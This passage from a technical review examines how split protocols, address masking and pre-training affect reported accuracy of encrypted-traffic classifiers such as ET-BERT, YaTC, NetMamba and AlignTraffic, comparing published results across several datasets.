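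Yet removing either field from a classifier that had all the others, and retraining it, changed macro-F1 by no more than 0.2 points on either dataset. The other fields probably identified the flow just as well. The ports, for instance, had even larger differences between the splits on ISCX-VPN, at 43.1 and 48.0 points. Researchers who remove one identifier at a time could therefore conclude that none matters, even if the classifier depends on at least one. ET-BERT is more likely to depend on sequence numbers because it does not receive the addresses or ports.

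### Classifying whole flows

A per-flow split can make a task look harder than the one an operator needs to solve. Many packets contain no application data and only acknowledge what the other computer has sent. These packets may look the same for different websites, so no classifier could identify the website from one of them alone. An operator who can wait for several packets has much more information, including their order and timing.

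Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested the models on flows of at least five packets. Here each flow is a single example, so it can't appear in both the training and test sets. The table gives the models' accuracy, in percent, on the 120 websites.

| Model | Frozen encoder | Trainable encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 20.5 | 55.3 |
| YaTC | 34.0 | 77.3 |
| NetMamba | 16.9 | 78.3 |
| TrafficFormer | 46.3 | 71.4 |
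| netFound | 28.0 | 90.8 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 71.3 | – |

The result for netFound shows that a classifier can do well on new flows, at least when they come from the same collection as its training data. With a trainable encoder and a per-flow split, netFound's accuracy was 39.9 percent on single packets and 90.8 percent on flows. It had more information than the other models because it could use up to 72 packets per flow, as well as their direction and timing. Most of the others used only the first five packets. Pcap-Encoder classified each of these five packets separately and chose the most common answer.

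The models were less accurate on the 16 ISCX-VPN applications. The five earlier models were between 52.4 and 60.0 percent accurate with trainable encoders, and Pcap-Encoder was 69.2 percent accurate with a frozen one. ET-BERT did worse on these flows (59.2 percent) than on single packets (82.8 percent). One reason may be that a long flow supplies many test packets but counts only once as a flow, so a model that recognises the longest flows scores higher on packets.

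ET-BERT's flow-level macro-F1 on the 120 websites was 51.5 percent, much lower than Lin and colleagues had reported. Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original data may have included the server's name, which the public version lacks, and Zhao and colleagues had balanced their training set, which left fewer examples. When they trained ET-BERT on an unbalanced set, still with a per-flow split, its score increased, though they do not say by how much. Training data can therefore affect the score even without leakage between packets, which is another reason not to attribute the whole fall in the packet experiments to leakage.

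### How newer studies report their splits

Since Zhao and colleagues released their paper in July 2025, some developers have added per-flow tests to their own evaluations. Ma, Yu and colleagues did so in *NetCoFi* (2026) for their model of the same name, which examines the most informative parts of a flow in detail and summarises the rest to save computation. They compared it with nine earlier methods on six datasets. Several of these researchers had also worked on the packets-per-flow experiment.

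For their main results, Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 80 percent of the data to training, 10 percent to validation and 10 percent to testing. They mention a grouped split only for CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic, where they kept each recording in one part. In all six datasets, each example consists of the first five packets of a flow, so a random split should keep packets of the same flow together, but it can put flows from one recording in both the training and test sets. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026), keeping each recording on one side of the split lowered macro-F1 from 0.992 to 0.567 on one of two datasets.

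A separate analysis repeats the two harder tasks from Zhao and colleagues' study, using a per-flow split and a balanced training set. The table gives NetCoFi's results in percent.

| Task | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 websites, single packets | 37.5 | 32.4 |
| 120 websites, flows | 78.2 | 75.7 |
| 16 VPN applications, single packets | 81.6 | 67.6 |
| 16 VPN applications, flows | 53.5 | 49.3 |

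NetCoFi's macro-F1 on the websites was 3.3 points higher than NetMamba's for single packets and 4.6 points higher for flows. NetCoFi did not lead on flows from the VPN applications, where ET-BERT and YaTC both had a macro-F1 of about 52.5 percent.

In the main results, NetCoFi's macro-F1 on the CSTNET-TLS1.3 websites was 82.8 percent without pre-training, compared with 75.7 percent in the stricter analysis. Both experiments classified whole flows, so the difference may come from balancing the training set rather than from the split. The stricter analysis also used both a per-flow split and balanced training data for single packets, so its low scores there could come from either or both.

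*Traffic-CBM* (2026), which bases its decisions on interpretable traffic features, removed or altered identifiers such as MAC addresses, IP addresses and ports. It also trained and tested all methods on the same split. This makes the comparison fairer, but all the methods may still benefit from a leak if the split places related traffic in both the training and test sets.

### What pre-training can learn without the leak

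The poor results for frozen encoders could mean that encrypted traffic contains little for pre-training to learn, or that earlier models used unsuitable training tasks. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) investigated both possibilities in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. They split the data by flow, hid the addresses and ports, and removed unencrypted flows from the older datasets.

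They first measured the mutual information between bytes, which is how much knowing one byte reduces uncertainty about another. It was close to zero in the encrypted parts of the payload and clearly higher in the readable parts, such as the opening messages of a TLS connection, where it was highest between adjacent bytes. These results support the view that models can't learn to predict ciphertext, but show that they can learn something from the surrounding protocol.

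To test whether the readable parts also help with classification, Liu and colleagues altered the payloads of the first five packets in flows from CSTNET-TLS1.3. In this dataset, the first packet often contains the server's reply to the Client Hello, and part of that reply is readable. The table gives the accuracy of their model, AlignTraffic.

| Change to the payloads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.35 |
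| Bytes of the first packet shuffled | 61.14 |
| Bytes of the other four packets shuffled | 89.04 |
| Bytes of all five packets shuffled | 63.28 |
| All bytes replaced with random values | 60.63 |

Shuffling the first packet lowered accuracy by 29 points, while shuffling the other four lowered it by only about one. This suggests that almost all the useful information in the payloads was in the first packet. If the model had not trained on shuffled payloads, part of the large drop could come from the unfamiliar input, because shuffling makes a handshake unrecognizable but leaves ciphertext looking much the same.

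Liu and colleagues explain why earlier pre-training tasks made poor use of this information. ET-BERT's two-byte units overlap, so its pre-training task also has a shortcut, copying a hidden unit's bytes from the units on either side. YaTC hides whole blocks of bytes, which removes the neighbouring bytes that would help most, and its reconstructions were mostly close to the average byte value.

They built two alternatives. ByteBERT has the same network design as ET-BERT but predicts single bytes, so no other unit contains a copy of the answer. TrafficDCNet predicts the next byte and learns how to group the bytes. AlignTraffic combines the two. It learns to map their outputs to similar representations when they come from the same traffic and to different ones when they don't, while still predicting hidden bytes. The table gives macro-F1 scores, in percent, for whole flows. ISCX-Direct is the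 part of the ISCX recordings made without a VPN.

| Model | CSTNET, frozen | CSTNET, trainable | ISCX-Direct, frozen | ISCX-Direct, trainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 11.5 | 60.0 | 3.8 | 56.9 |
| YaTC | 35.8 | 74.4 | 55.1 | 61.3 |
| NetMamba | 11.8 | 77.1 | 24.5 | 65.6 |
| Pcap-Encoder | – | 61.9 | – | 68.5 |
| Best simple model | – | 58.5 | – | 69.1 |
| ByteBERT | 48.9 | 86.2 | 62.6 | 77.4 |
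| TrafficDCNet | 58.8 | 86.0 | 63.7 | 67.7 |
| AlignTraffic | 64.2 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 83.9 |

The earlier models' scores on CSTNET are similar to those Zhao and colleagues reported with trainable encoders, which were 74.8 percent for YaTC and 76.0 percent for NetMamba. The new models did much better even when frozen, which is good evidence that pre-training can teach an encoder something useful about traffic. The average share of a flow's five nearest neighbours with the same label also rose, from 0.065 for ET-BERT to 0.727 for AlignTraffic. Each flow counted as one example, so packets of the same flow could not inflate this figure.

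The results with trainable encoders are less clear evidence for pre-training, because ByteBERT differs from ET-BERT in its input format as well as in what it learns to predict. Training both models from random weights would show how much of the improvement from 60.0 to 86.2 percent comes from the input format alone. Liu and colleagues also designed the models that performed best. AlignTraffic performs better but is slower, taking 62.8 milliseconds to process an input, compared with 17.5 for ET-BERT.

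AlignTraffic's advantage disappeared on single packets from CSTNET, where its macro-F1 was 25.0 percent. ByteBERT reached 37.2 percent, and the best simple model, which received header fields and readable TLS information directly, reached 63.7 percent. Most packets come after the handshake and contain little readable payload, so a model that learned mainly from the start of a flow has little information for classifying them.

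All the models did poorly on single packets of Tor traffic, where encryption also hides the application's own handshake. The highest macro-F1 was 25.8 percent. ET-BERT scored 19.3 percent, although Lin and colleagues had reported 99.2 percent for it on Tor applications. The two studies prepared the data differently, so the leak may not explain the whole difference. But after filtering, the dataset had 1,846,917 packets from only 68 flows, or about 27,000 per flow on average. Under a per-packet split, nearly every test packet would have had thousands of packets from the same flow in the training set. The models had at most a few dozen independent examples to learn from under a per-flow split, and the test scores also depend on very few flows.

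## Hiding addresses and other identifying fields

A per-flow split stops a classifier from matching a test packet to labelled packets of the same flow, but it does not hide which server sent the packet. One server usually takes part in many flows, so its address can appear in both the training and test sets. Many developers therefore anonymise the traffic by hiding addresses and other identifying fields from the classifier. Some of these fields may be useful in deployment, and hiding a field does not always remove the information it carried.

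### Ways to hide a field

Deletion removes a field's bytes, so the input becomes shorter and everything after it moves forward. ET-BERT deletes the whole IP header, which also removes the packet's length and time to live (TTL). Zeroing keeps the field in place but sets it to zero in every packet, as NetMamba does with addresses and ports.

Random replacement fills the field with random numbers, and its effect depends on how often the number changes. If every packet gets a new number, only the field's position and format are preserved. If all packets in a flow share one number and each flow gets a new one, the server is hidden but the flow's packets can still be linked. Under a per-packet split, this number identifies the flow even better than the original addresses did, because several flows can share the same addresses. A description of addresses as "randomised" is therefore incomplete unless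 it specifies how often the number changes.

Consistent remapping replaces every occurrence of an address in the dataset with the same substitute. This can protect the privacy of the people whose traffic researchers recorded, but a classifier can memorise the substitutes as easily as the originals. The classifier may lose only information about how addresses are related, such as the fact that neighbouring addresses often belong to the same organisation.

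Relative encoding replaces a value with its difference from another value in the same flow. For example, the sequence numbers 3,000,000,000, 3,000,001,400 and 3,000,002,800 become 0, 1,400 and 2,800. This removes the random starting value but keeps the amount of data sent. The difference between two addresses isn't meaningful, but developers can replace addresses with the packet's direction. *FlowCLIP* (Choi, 2026) gives a model no addresses and marks direction by the sign of the packet size, which is positive for packets from client to server and negative for replies.

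The table shows what a classifier can still learn from the altered address fields alone.

| Method | Can link packets of one flow | Can link different flows to one server |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or zeroing | No | No |
| New random value for each packet | No | No |
| New random value for each flow | Yes | No |
| One substitute throughout the dataset | Yes | Yes |
| Direction instead of addresses | No | No |

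Zhao and colleagues randomised addresses and TTL values when they pre-trained Pcap-Encoder to answer questions about packet headers. The question "What is the destination IP address of the packet?" still had an answer, so the network could learn to read the field without memorising common addresses. The researchers consider it a mistake to remove any header information during pre-training, and leave the developers of the final classifier to decide what to hide.

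Information about an address can also survive in the IP checksum, which routers use to detect damaged headers. The sender adds up the rest of the header in two-byte units, including both addresses, and stores the complement of the sum. Anyone who can see the checksum and the other fields can recover the sum of the address units:

address sum = −(checksum + sum of the other fields), modulo 65,535

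This sum is the same in both directions because swapping the source and destination does not change it. Two unrelated pairs of addresses would have the same sum only about once in 65,535 cases. A classifier would have to learn this addition to exploit the sum fully, which may be difficult, but developers can prevent this by hiding the checksum as well, as PTU's developers do for their pre-trained traffic model.

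### How much classifiers lose without addresses

Zhao and colleagues measured how much addresses help models by training with and without them. They used a per-flow split, and for the models without addresses they removed them from both the training and test data. The table gives macro-F1, in percent, for single packets. XGBoost is another method that builds decision trees in sequence, and the multilayer perceptron is a small neural network. Pcap-Encoder had a frozen encoder.

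| Model | 120 websites, with addresses | 120 websites, without | 16 VPN applications, with addresses | 16 VPN applications, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.0 | 39.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| XGBoost | 82.0 | 41.3 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| LightGBM | 82.4 | 40.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 68.8 | 30.5 | 65.1 | 52.5 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 63.7 | 13.0 | 71.0 | 52.5 |

On the websites, every model lost between 38 and 51 points, so the addresses must have carried information that also applied to new flows, at least within this collection. Pcap-Encoder relied mostly on the headers. Removing the payload left its score on the websites almost unchanged at 63.6 percent, while removing the IP and TCP headers lowered it to 1.5 percent.

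The losses on the VPN applications were smaller, between 8 and 19 points. One possible reason is that traffic inside a VPN goes to the VPN's server whatever application produced it, so the visible address is less useful for identifying the application. Yu and colleagues found a similar loss on this dataset with a linear classifier and a per-flow split. The classifier's macro-F1 fell from 68.4 to 60.1 percent when they hid hardware addresses, IP addresses, ports and each packet's position in the recording.

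These experiments do not separate the effect of the server's address from that of the client's. A server's address may identify a website. A client's address identifies only the computer that visited it, but a classifier could still use clients' addresses as a shortcut if some users visited only a few of the websites. Comparing the source field with the destination field would not separate the two effects, because a server is the source of some packets and the destination of others. Researchers could instead hide only the client's address, in whichever field it appears, and retrain the classifier.

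### Fields that take the place of addresses

With a per-packet split, removing addresses lowered the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' random forest in identifying websites only from 98.9 to 92.6 percent. In the per-flow experiment, the classifier lost about half its macro-F1 without addresses, so a researcher who used only the per-packet split might underestimate how much it relies on them. The two results use different measures, but accuracy and macro-F1 differed by less than 10 points for every model in the study's main tests on these websites.

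The loss under the per-packet split can be small because other fields still link test packets to the training data. Zhao and colleagues write that sequence and acknowledgement numbers became the most important fields once the addresses were gone. But their chart ranks the TCP window size first and the TTL second, followed by the acknowledgement number, the IP checksum, the sequence number, the IP identification number and the packet length.

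The forest could still have relied heavily on matching flows, even though the sequence and acknowledgement numbers each rank below the window size in the chart. When two fields contain similar information, a forest may use one in some trees and the other in the rest, which divides the importance between them. The two numbers together might therefore matter more than the window size.

The TTL probably helps in another way. A server's operating system sets the starting value and each router on the path subtracts one, so the recorded value depends on the server's operating system and its distance from the recording point. Many servers share the same TTL, so it cannot identify a website by itself, but combined with the window size it can narrow the choice. Unlike a sequence number, it can still be informative in a new flow. It may still fail on another network, where packets from the same server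 pass through a different number of routers.

### Changing only the test data

When researchers hide a field only in the test data, the classifier may score lower because the input is unfamiliar, as with edited images. In a matched comparison, they also hide the field in the training data and train a new classifier.

Yu and colleagues ran both comparisons on IP addresses, either setting them to zero or remapping them for each flow. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. ET-BERT classified single packets from the 120 CSTNET-TLS1.3 websites, while YaTC and NetMamba classified the first five packets of flows from USTC-TFC, the dataset of ordinary applications and malware.

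| Model | Change to addresses | Original | Changed in test only | Changed in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | Remapped per flow | 82.4 | 5.4 | 33.0 |
| ET-BERT | Set to zero | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
| YaTC | Remapped per flow | 99.4 | 89.0 | 99.4 |
| YaTC | Set to zero | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba | Remapped per flow | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.2 |
| NetMamba | Set to zero | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

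Zeroing the addresses in only the test data lowered YaTC's score by 11 points and NetMamba's by 13. Zeroing them in the training data as well restored both scores. Yu and colleagues conclude that the drops were largely due to the mismatch between training and test data. The restored scores show that a model can do this task without addresses.

A classifier retrained without addresses can match the original's accuracy even if the original relied on them completely. Suppose two fields each identify the application perfectly, and a classifier uses only the first. If researchers hide that field in the test data, the classifier can only guess. If they retrain without the field, the new classifier can use the second one and be just as accurate. But if an operator had already deployed the original classifier, it would still fail when the first field changed.

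One way to separate a classifier's reliance on addresses from its unfamiliarity with zeroed ones is to train it on a mixture of real and zeroed addresses. Because it would have seen both kinds of input, the difference between its scores on real and zeroed test data would show how much it gained from the addresses. However, it might rely on addresses less than a classifier trained only on real ones.

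After matched training, ET-BERT's score with zeroed addresses rose from 4.3 to 35.3 percent, still 47.1 points below the original. Yu and colleagues suggest that the change may have removed information the task requires, or that the altered input may be incompatible with what ET-BERT learned in pre-training. Both explanations may apply.

The results for simpler models support the first explanation. The random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM had no pre-training, yet they lost 39 to 42 points on the same websites when Zhao and colleagues removed the addresses. Lost information could therefore account for most of ET-BERT's gap, although the two studies prepared their data separately. Repeating the comparison with an ET-BERT trained from random weights would show how much pre-training contributes.

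Yu and colleagues do not say how they split the data for this comparison. ET-BERT's matched score suggests a per-flow split, because Zhao and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 96.8 percent for ET-BERT under a per-packet split, also without IP addresses. The 47-point gap does not explain ET-BERT's high published scores, because the model's usual preprocessing deletes the IP header.

The difference between ET-BERT and the other two models may come from the data rather than the models. Flows from USTC-TFC contain many clues besides the address, including readable payloads, while single packets from the websites contain few.

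*Beyond Measurement Metrics* also reports that retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. A convolutional network trained on the first 600 bytes of packets from ISCX-VPN, with the IP addresses hidden, was 93.6 percent accurate. Its accuracy fell to 50.2 percent when the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers were also hidden in the test data, but a network trained without those fields reached 91.1 percent.

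A tree-based classifier given only the two ports and the sequence number was 93.3 percent accurate. The paper concludes that shortcut features account for much of the performance. This is plausible for the original network, given the high score from three fields and the drop in accuracy when fields were hidden only during testing. But the retrained network must have found other information that worked almost as well. If packets from the same flow appeared in both the training and test sets, that information could have been another flow identifier, such as the TCP timestamp. The retrained network's score alone does not show that it learned how the applications behave.

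### Controlling how many source addresses overlap

Yu and colleagues also varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets, from none to all, while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Without hiding any fields, going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33.3 points for the linear classifier and 32.1 points for ET-BERT. They then hid IP addresses, ports, hardware addresses and each packet's position in the recording, and retrained both models. The same increase in overlap now raised accuracy by only about 8 points.

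The difference of roughly 24 to 25 points therefore depends on the hidden fields. Because Yu and colleagues hid several fields at once, the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from IP addresses alone. In a related test on the CSTNET-TLS1.3 websites, removing only the source address and retraining the linear classifier lowered its macro-F1 by 22.4 points, while removing only the destination address changed it by 0.4 points.

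The remaining 8 points could come from fields such as the TTL and window size, which can also help identify a computer. If the overlap put packets of the same flow in both the training and test sets, sequence numbers could have helped too. Packet sizes may also be a legitimate cause, because a server that sends similar content every time produces packets of similar sizes.

Masking should make little difference when the training and test sets share no source addresses, since memorising an address then doesn't help. Yu and colleagues found this for the linear classifier on the websites. When they kept all packets from each source address on one side of the split, the classifier's macro-F1 was just 37.6 percent with every field visible, and hiding the identifiers changed it only slightly.

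An accuracy gain from addresses shared between the training and test data may carry over to deployment, depending on how many of the servers users connect to were also in the training data. If most were, a test with no overlap would underestimate how well the classifier works, and if most are new, a test with complete overlap would overestimate it.

### Is an address a shortcut?

Many developers treat addresses as shortcuts. *ProtoTab* (2026) describes a model that learns from header fields but excludes IP addresses because they are specific to a dataset and may cause overfitting. Choi objects to using addresses because an address belongs to a particular host, service or content delivery network (CDN) only at a particular time. A CDN delivers many websites from its own servers and can move a website from one address to another.

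*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) points out that addresses may predict well in an unchanging network but become unreliable under dynamic addressing or network address translation (NAT). Dynamic addressing changes a device's address from time to time, and NAT lets many devices share one public address.

Ma and colleagues cleared addresses and ports even in their per-flow tests of NetCoFi, to weaken what they call explicit flow identifiers. The per-flow split already prevents the model from copying labels within a flow, so clearing the addresses mainly stops it from recognising servers. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the servers' addresses will stay the same.

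A study of real traffic shows how useful addresses can be. In *Encrypted traffic classification*, Luxemburk, Hynek and Čejka (2023) built a classifier that only looked up which web services it had seen at each destination address. They trained it on one week of traffic from a Czech research and education network, with 102 services that use the encrypted transport protocol QUIC. They tested it on 20 million flows from the following three weeks and compared it with two models that used packet sizes, timing and flow statistics but no addresses.

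| Classifier | Accuracy, service | Accuracy, provider |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses only | 68.7 | 99.0 |
| LightGBM | 80.9 | 98.3 |
| Neural network | 77.4 | 97.9 |

The address almost always identified the provider, such as Google or Facebook, and did so slightly better than the other models. It was worse at identifying the exact service. Google alone accounted for 27 of the services, and an address shared by several services cannot distinguish between them.

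Luxemburk and colleagues also cite *Assessing the Privacy Benefits of Domain Name Encryption* (2019), which studied the link between website names and addresses from nine places around the world. They summarize it as finding that popular services tend to keep the same dedicated addresses for a long time. Yet Choi cites Luxemburk and colleagues as evidence that address-based classifiers can fail when services change addresses, as some services hosted by CDNs did. Both can be true, because most services can keep their addresses while a few change theirs. Three weeks is also too short to show how well the addresses would work after a year.

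Even when domain names stay at the same addresses, shared hosting limits how well an address identifies a domain name. Trevisan, Soro and colleagues (2020) note in *Does Domain Name Encryption Increase Users' Privacy?* that most addresses host only one domain name, but those addresses accounted for only 24 percent of the traffic they recorded on a university campus in July 2019. Most of the rest came from large services, CDNs and hosting companies that put many names behind a few addresses.

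An address can still narrow down the possible domain names. Trevisan and colleagues used the server's address to find the organisation that ran it, and trained a separate random forest for each of 37 organisations' networks to identify the exact domain name from features such as packet sizes and timing. The forests reached an F1 score above 0.8 for about 80 percent of the names, on traffic from users who were not in the training data. For 11 of the 37 organisations, all the traffic belonged to a single website, so the address alone identified it.

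Whether an address is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended deployment. Suppose a share *p* of flows in deployment have addresses that still mean what they meant in training, and treat Yu and colleagues' per-flow remapping as a simulation of servers that have moved. An ET-BERT trained with addresses would then score roughly

82.4*p* + 5.4(1 − *p*)

while one trained with zeroed addresses would score 35.3 whatever happened to the addresses. Keeping them is better when *p* is above (35.3 − 5.4)/(82.4 − 5.4), or about 39 percent. For YaTC on USTC-TFC, the version without addresses does at least as well for every value of *p*, so there is no reason to keep them.

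The 39 percent figure is only a rough guide because macro-F1 is not a simple average over flows. It also assumes that servers move to addresses the classifier has never seen. If another website takes over an old address, the classifier may confidently give the wrong answer, which makes it less attractive to keep addresses in the input.

An operator who classifies traffic on its own network and updates the model every week can reasonably use server addresses. A developer who sells one model to many operators has more reason to hide them, as does a researcher testing whether packet sizes and timing alone reveal a website. For malware detection, Luxemburk and colleagues note that lists of known addresses are simple and efficient but often raise false alarms, because they become outdated or harmless services share the same addresses.

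## Splitting by recording, host, server and date

Packet sizes, timing and fields such as the TTL can reveal which computer, recording or network a flow came from, even without addresses. A per-flow split does not prevent a classifier from using these clues. Ma and colleagues describe this split as stricter and closer to real use on unseen flows, but it only keeps the packets of one flow together. Two flows from the same recording, phone or server can still be divided between the training and test sets, as can two flows with identical packet sizes.

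### Computers the classifier has not seen

Yu and colleagues compared a random split by flow with an initiator-disjoint split, which keeps all flows opened by the same computer on the same side of the split. Both splits kept the packets of each flow together. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

| Model | ISCX-VPN, random by flow | ISCX-VPN, new initiators | USTC-TFC, random by flow | USTC-TFC, new initiators |
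|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |

YaTC lost 55 points on ISCX-VPN and NetMamba lost 49. On USTC-TFC, both lost between 23 and 24. YaTC's lead over the linear classifier on ISCX-VPN also shrank, from 28 points under the random split to 4 on new computers.

The usual preprocessing for YaTC and NetMamba hides addresses. If Yu and colleagues followed it here, the models must have benefited from other similarities between flows of the same computer. These similarities may come from the recording rather than the computer. Most flows in a recording probably start from the computer being recorded, so holding out computers also tends to hold out recordings. Holding out computers may also leave few training examples of an application that only one or two computers used. Yu and colleagues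 scored all models on the same classes in each run, but they do not say how many computers the datasets contain.

### When the recording gives away the label

Sharma, Saini and Behl, in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, compared several splits on two datasets collected in very different ways. Choi, Kim and Ko made one of the datasets, described in *5G Traffic Datasets*, by recording 15 applications on one South Korean operator's network between May and October 2022. They ran one application at a time on stationary phones, with no background traffic. Every recording therefore has a single label, and a classifier can label traffic correctly by recognising which recording it came from.

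The other dataset, CESNET-QUIC22, is the Czech network traffic that Luxemburk and colleagues used to test address lookup. Luxemburk, Hynek and colleagues (2023) collected it at the edge of a network with about half a million users, where flows from many people and services are mixed together.

Sharma, Saini and Behl tested FlowCon-X, their own neural network, and AppScanner, a random forest from 2016 that uses summary statistics of packet sizes. Neither model received addresses. The models classified traffic into six types of service in the 5G data and 18 categories in the QUIC data. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. The FlowCon-X scores are averages over several runs, eight for each QUIC split.

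| Split | 5G, FlowCon-X | 5G, AppScanner | QUIC, FlowCon-X | QUIC, AppScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random by flow | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| By recording (5G) or day (QUIC) | 0.567 | 0.640 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Earlier flows for training, later for testing | 0.433 | 0.255 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| By server | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.566 |

Keeping each 5G recording on one side of the train-test split lowered FlowCon-X's score by more than 0.42. Splitting by date lowered it further, but the size of that drop is uncertain because the preprint gives 0.433 in its table and 0.391 in its text. The 5G recordings span five months, so splitting by date also separates different application versions and network conditions.

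The way the experiment defines a flow may make the effect of the recording look larger than it is. Sharma, Saini and Behl cut every conversation between a phone and a server into segments of at most ten seconds and counted each segment as a flow. Choi, Kim and Ko recorded the gaming platform Roblox for 25 hours, so a single connection that stayed open throughout would count as about 9,000 flows. Under a random split, most of its test segments would have a neighbouring segment in the training set. A split that kept whole conversations together would show how much of the drop comes from this overlap.

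Several applications also have only one or two recordings, so an entire application can fall on one side of the split. In at least one of the splits, all the Roblox traffic was in the test set. The model had to classify it as "metaverse" traffic when the only training examples of that class came from Zepeto, the other application in it. Sharma, Saini and Behl acknowledge that this tests the model on new applications as well as new recordings.

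Roblox alone probably does not explain the fall. A model that scored zero on the metaverse class and 0.992 on the other five would have a macro-F1 of about 0.83. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because Roblox flows assigned to other classes would reduce those classes' precision.

Other models also did much better on new recordings. XGBoost reached 0.849 with 13 flow statistics, which Sharma, Saini and Behl attribute to the labels, because the six types of service differ in how much data they send. With application labels instead, the same method scored 0.604. XGBoost with the first 20 packet sizes scored about the same on both, with 0.703 on services and 0.694 on applications. The choice of model and labels can therefore matter nearly as much as the split, despite the preprint's title.

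### Why only the server split mattered on the QUIC traffic

Sharma, Saini and Behl also split the QUIC data by client, and FlowCon-X had a macro-F1 of 0.779. Splits by flow, day, date and client all gave about 0.78, and only the split by server lowered the score.

Their sampling partly explains why the day made no difference. They took 400 flows from every category on each of 28 days, so the day gives no information about the category. In the 5G data, by contrast, anyone who knows which recording a flow came from also knows its category.

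The same difference between the two datasets may explain why the client result seems to conflict with the initiator test on ISCX-VPN. A person on a large network uses many services, so recognising their computer does little to identify the service. In a laboratory, one computer may have produced most of the traffic for a particular application, so recognising that computer could help identify the application.

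Sharma, Saini and Behl call the random, date and client splits statistically indistinguishable from the split by day, and describe their tests as adequately powered. But a non-significant result does not prove that two splits are equivalent, and these tests could easily miss a small but real difference. With eight pairs of runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used can meet the strictest threshold in their correction for four comparisons (0.05/4 = 0.0125) only when all eight differences point the same way. The p-value is then 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, and the next lowest possible value is 0.0156.

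The scores are better evidence. The three averages were within 0.0013 of the average for the split by day, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.006. If the runs were independent, a 95 percent interval for each difference would extend about 0.006 either way. A difference as large as the 0.192 caused by the server split is therefore very unlikely, at least for this model and sample.

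### A change in the same traffic over time

The date can still matter in this traffic. Luxemburk and colleagues trained their classifiers on week 1 and also scored them separately on each of the three test weeks. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, at identifying the exact service.

| Classifier | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 87.3 | 77.9 | 76.9 |
| Neural network | 86.3 | 72.8 | 72.4 |
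| LightGBM without the first eight packets | 87.4 | 83.8 | 83.1 |
| Neural network without the first eight packets | 88.0 | 84.8 | 84.3 |
| Server address lookup | 69.2 | 69.2 | 67.8 |

During week 2, the neural network's average recall on Google's services fell from about 92 to 67 percent, while its recall on other services stayed stable. The model still identified the provider correctly about 98 percent of the time, so it was mostly confusing Google's services with one another.

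Luxemburk and colleagues suspected that the drop came from a change to Google's certificate, a file that a server sends at the start of a connection to prove its identity. QUIC encrypts the certificate, but its size affects the sizes of the visible packets. Public logs showed that Google had added two names to its certificate on 1 November 2022, which made it larger. The researchers had no record of when each server began using the new certificate. To test the idea, they zeroed the sizes, times and directions of the first eight packets and retrained the models. The neural network then lost 3 points between weeks 2 and 3, instead of 13.

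This supports their explanation, though those packets also contain other parts of the handshake. The certificate's size seems to have been a shortcut that could work for weeks and then fail within days. It changed eight times in the four months from November 2022.

The date split in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* would have missed this change, because the earliest 70 percent of the flows were used for training. Those flows run to about 19 November and so include traffic from after the drop. Giving all 18 categories equal weight may also have reduced the effect of Google's services, which make up about 56 percent of the full dataset. Sharma, Saini and Behl recognise that their six-day test period is too short to measure how a classifier's performance changes over time. A dataset such as *CESNET-TLS-Year22*, which covers a year of traffic from the Czech network, allows a better test.

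### Probing one identifier at a time

Sharma, Saini and Behl propose the identifier probe, a quick way to find out which split a dataset needs. Before training any classifier, researchers fit a decision tree to a single identifier, such as the server's address or the number of the recording, and score it under each possible split. A high score means that the identifier predicts the label and still does so in the test set under that split.

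| Dataset and identifier | Split | Macro-F1 of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5G, server address | Random by flow | 0.999 |
| 5G, server address | By recording | 0.765 |
| 5G, recording | Random by flow | 0.983 |
| 5G, recording | By recording | 0.000 |
| QUIC, server address | Random by flow | 0.772 |
| QUIC, server address | By server | 0.026 |
| QUIC, server name | Random by flow | 0.967 |
| QUIC, server name | By server | 0.791 |

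The random split of the 5G data puts the same recordings in both the training and test sets, so the recording probe scores well by learning which service belongs to each recording. A complete lookup table would score 1, because each recording has one label. The probe scored 0.983, probably because the tree's depth is limited.

Under the split by recording, every recording in the test set is new to the tree, so what it learned is useless. The tree scored 0.000, meaning it got no flows right, perhaps because of how it handles unseen values. Always answering with the most common service would have scored 0.056. The result confirms that the recordings were separated correctly, but any identifier's probe should fail when researchers split the data by that identifier.

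Under the split by recording, the server address alone still scored 0.765, well above FlowCon-X's 0.567, and the destination port scored 0.598. Sharma, Saini and Behl recommend choosing a split under which every probe's score falls towards that of always guessing the most common class. The split by recording does not meet this rule on the 5G data, although they say the rule selects it.

Their recommended split for the QUIC data does not satisfy the rule either, because the server-name probe still scores 0.791. The probe scores this high because Luxemburk and colleagues assigned the labels by looking up server names in a list of services, so a name should predict the label wherever it appears.

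Sharma, Saini and Behl treat 0.967 as the highest score any classifier could reach on these labels, but someone with the original list could reproduce every label exactly. The tree may have got some labels wrong because its depth was limited or some names were missing from its training data. The main limitation is that a score against these labels measures agreement with the list, which nobody has checked against the services people were using.

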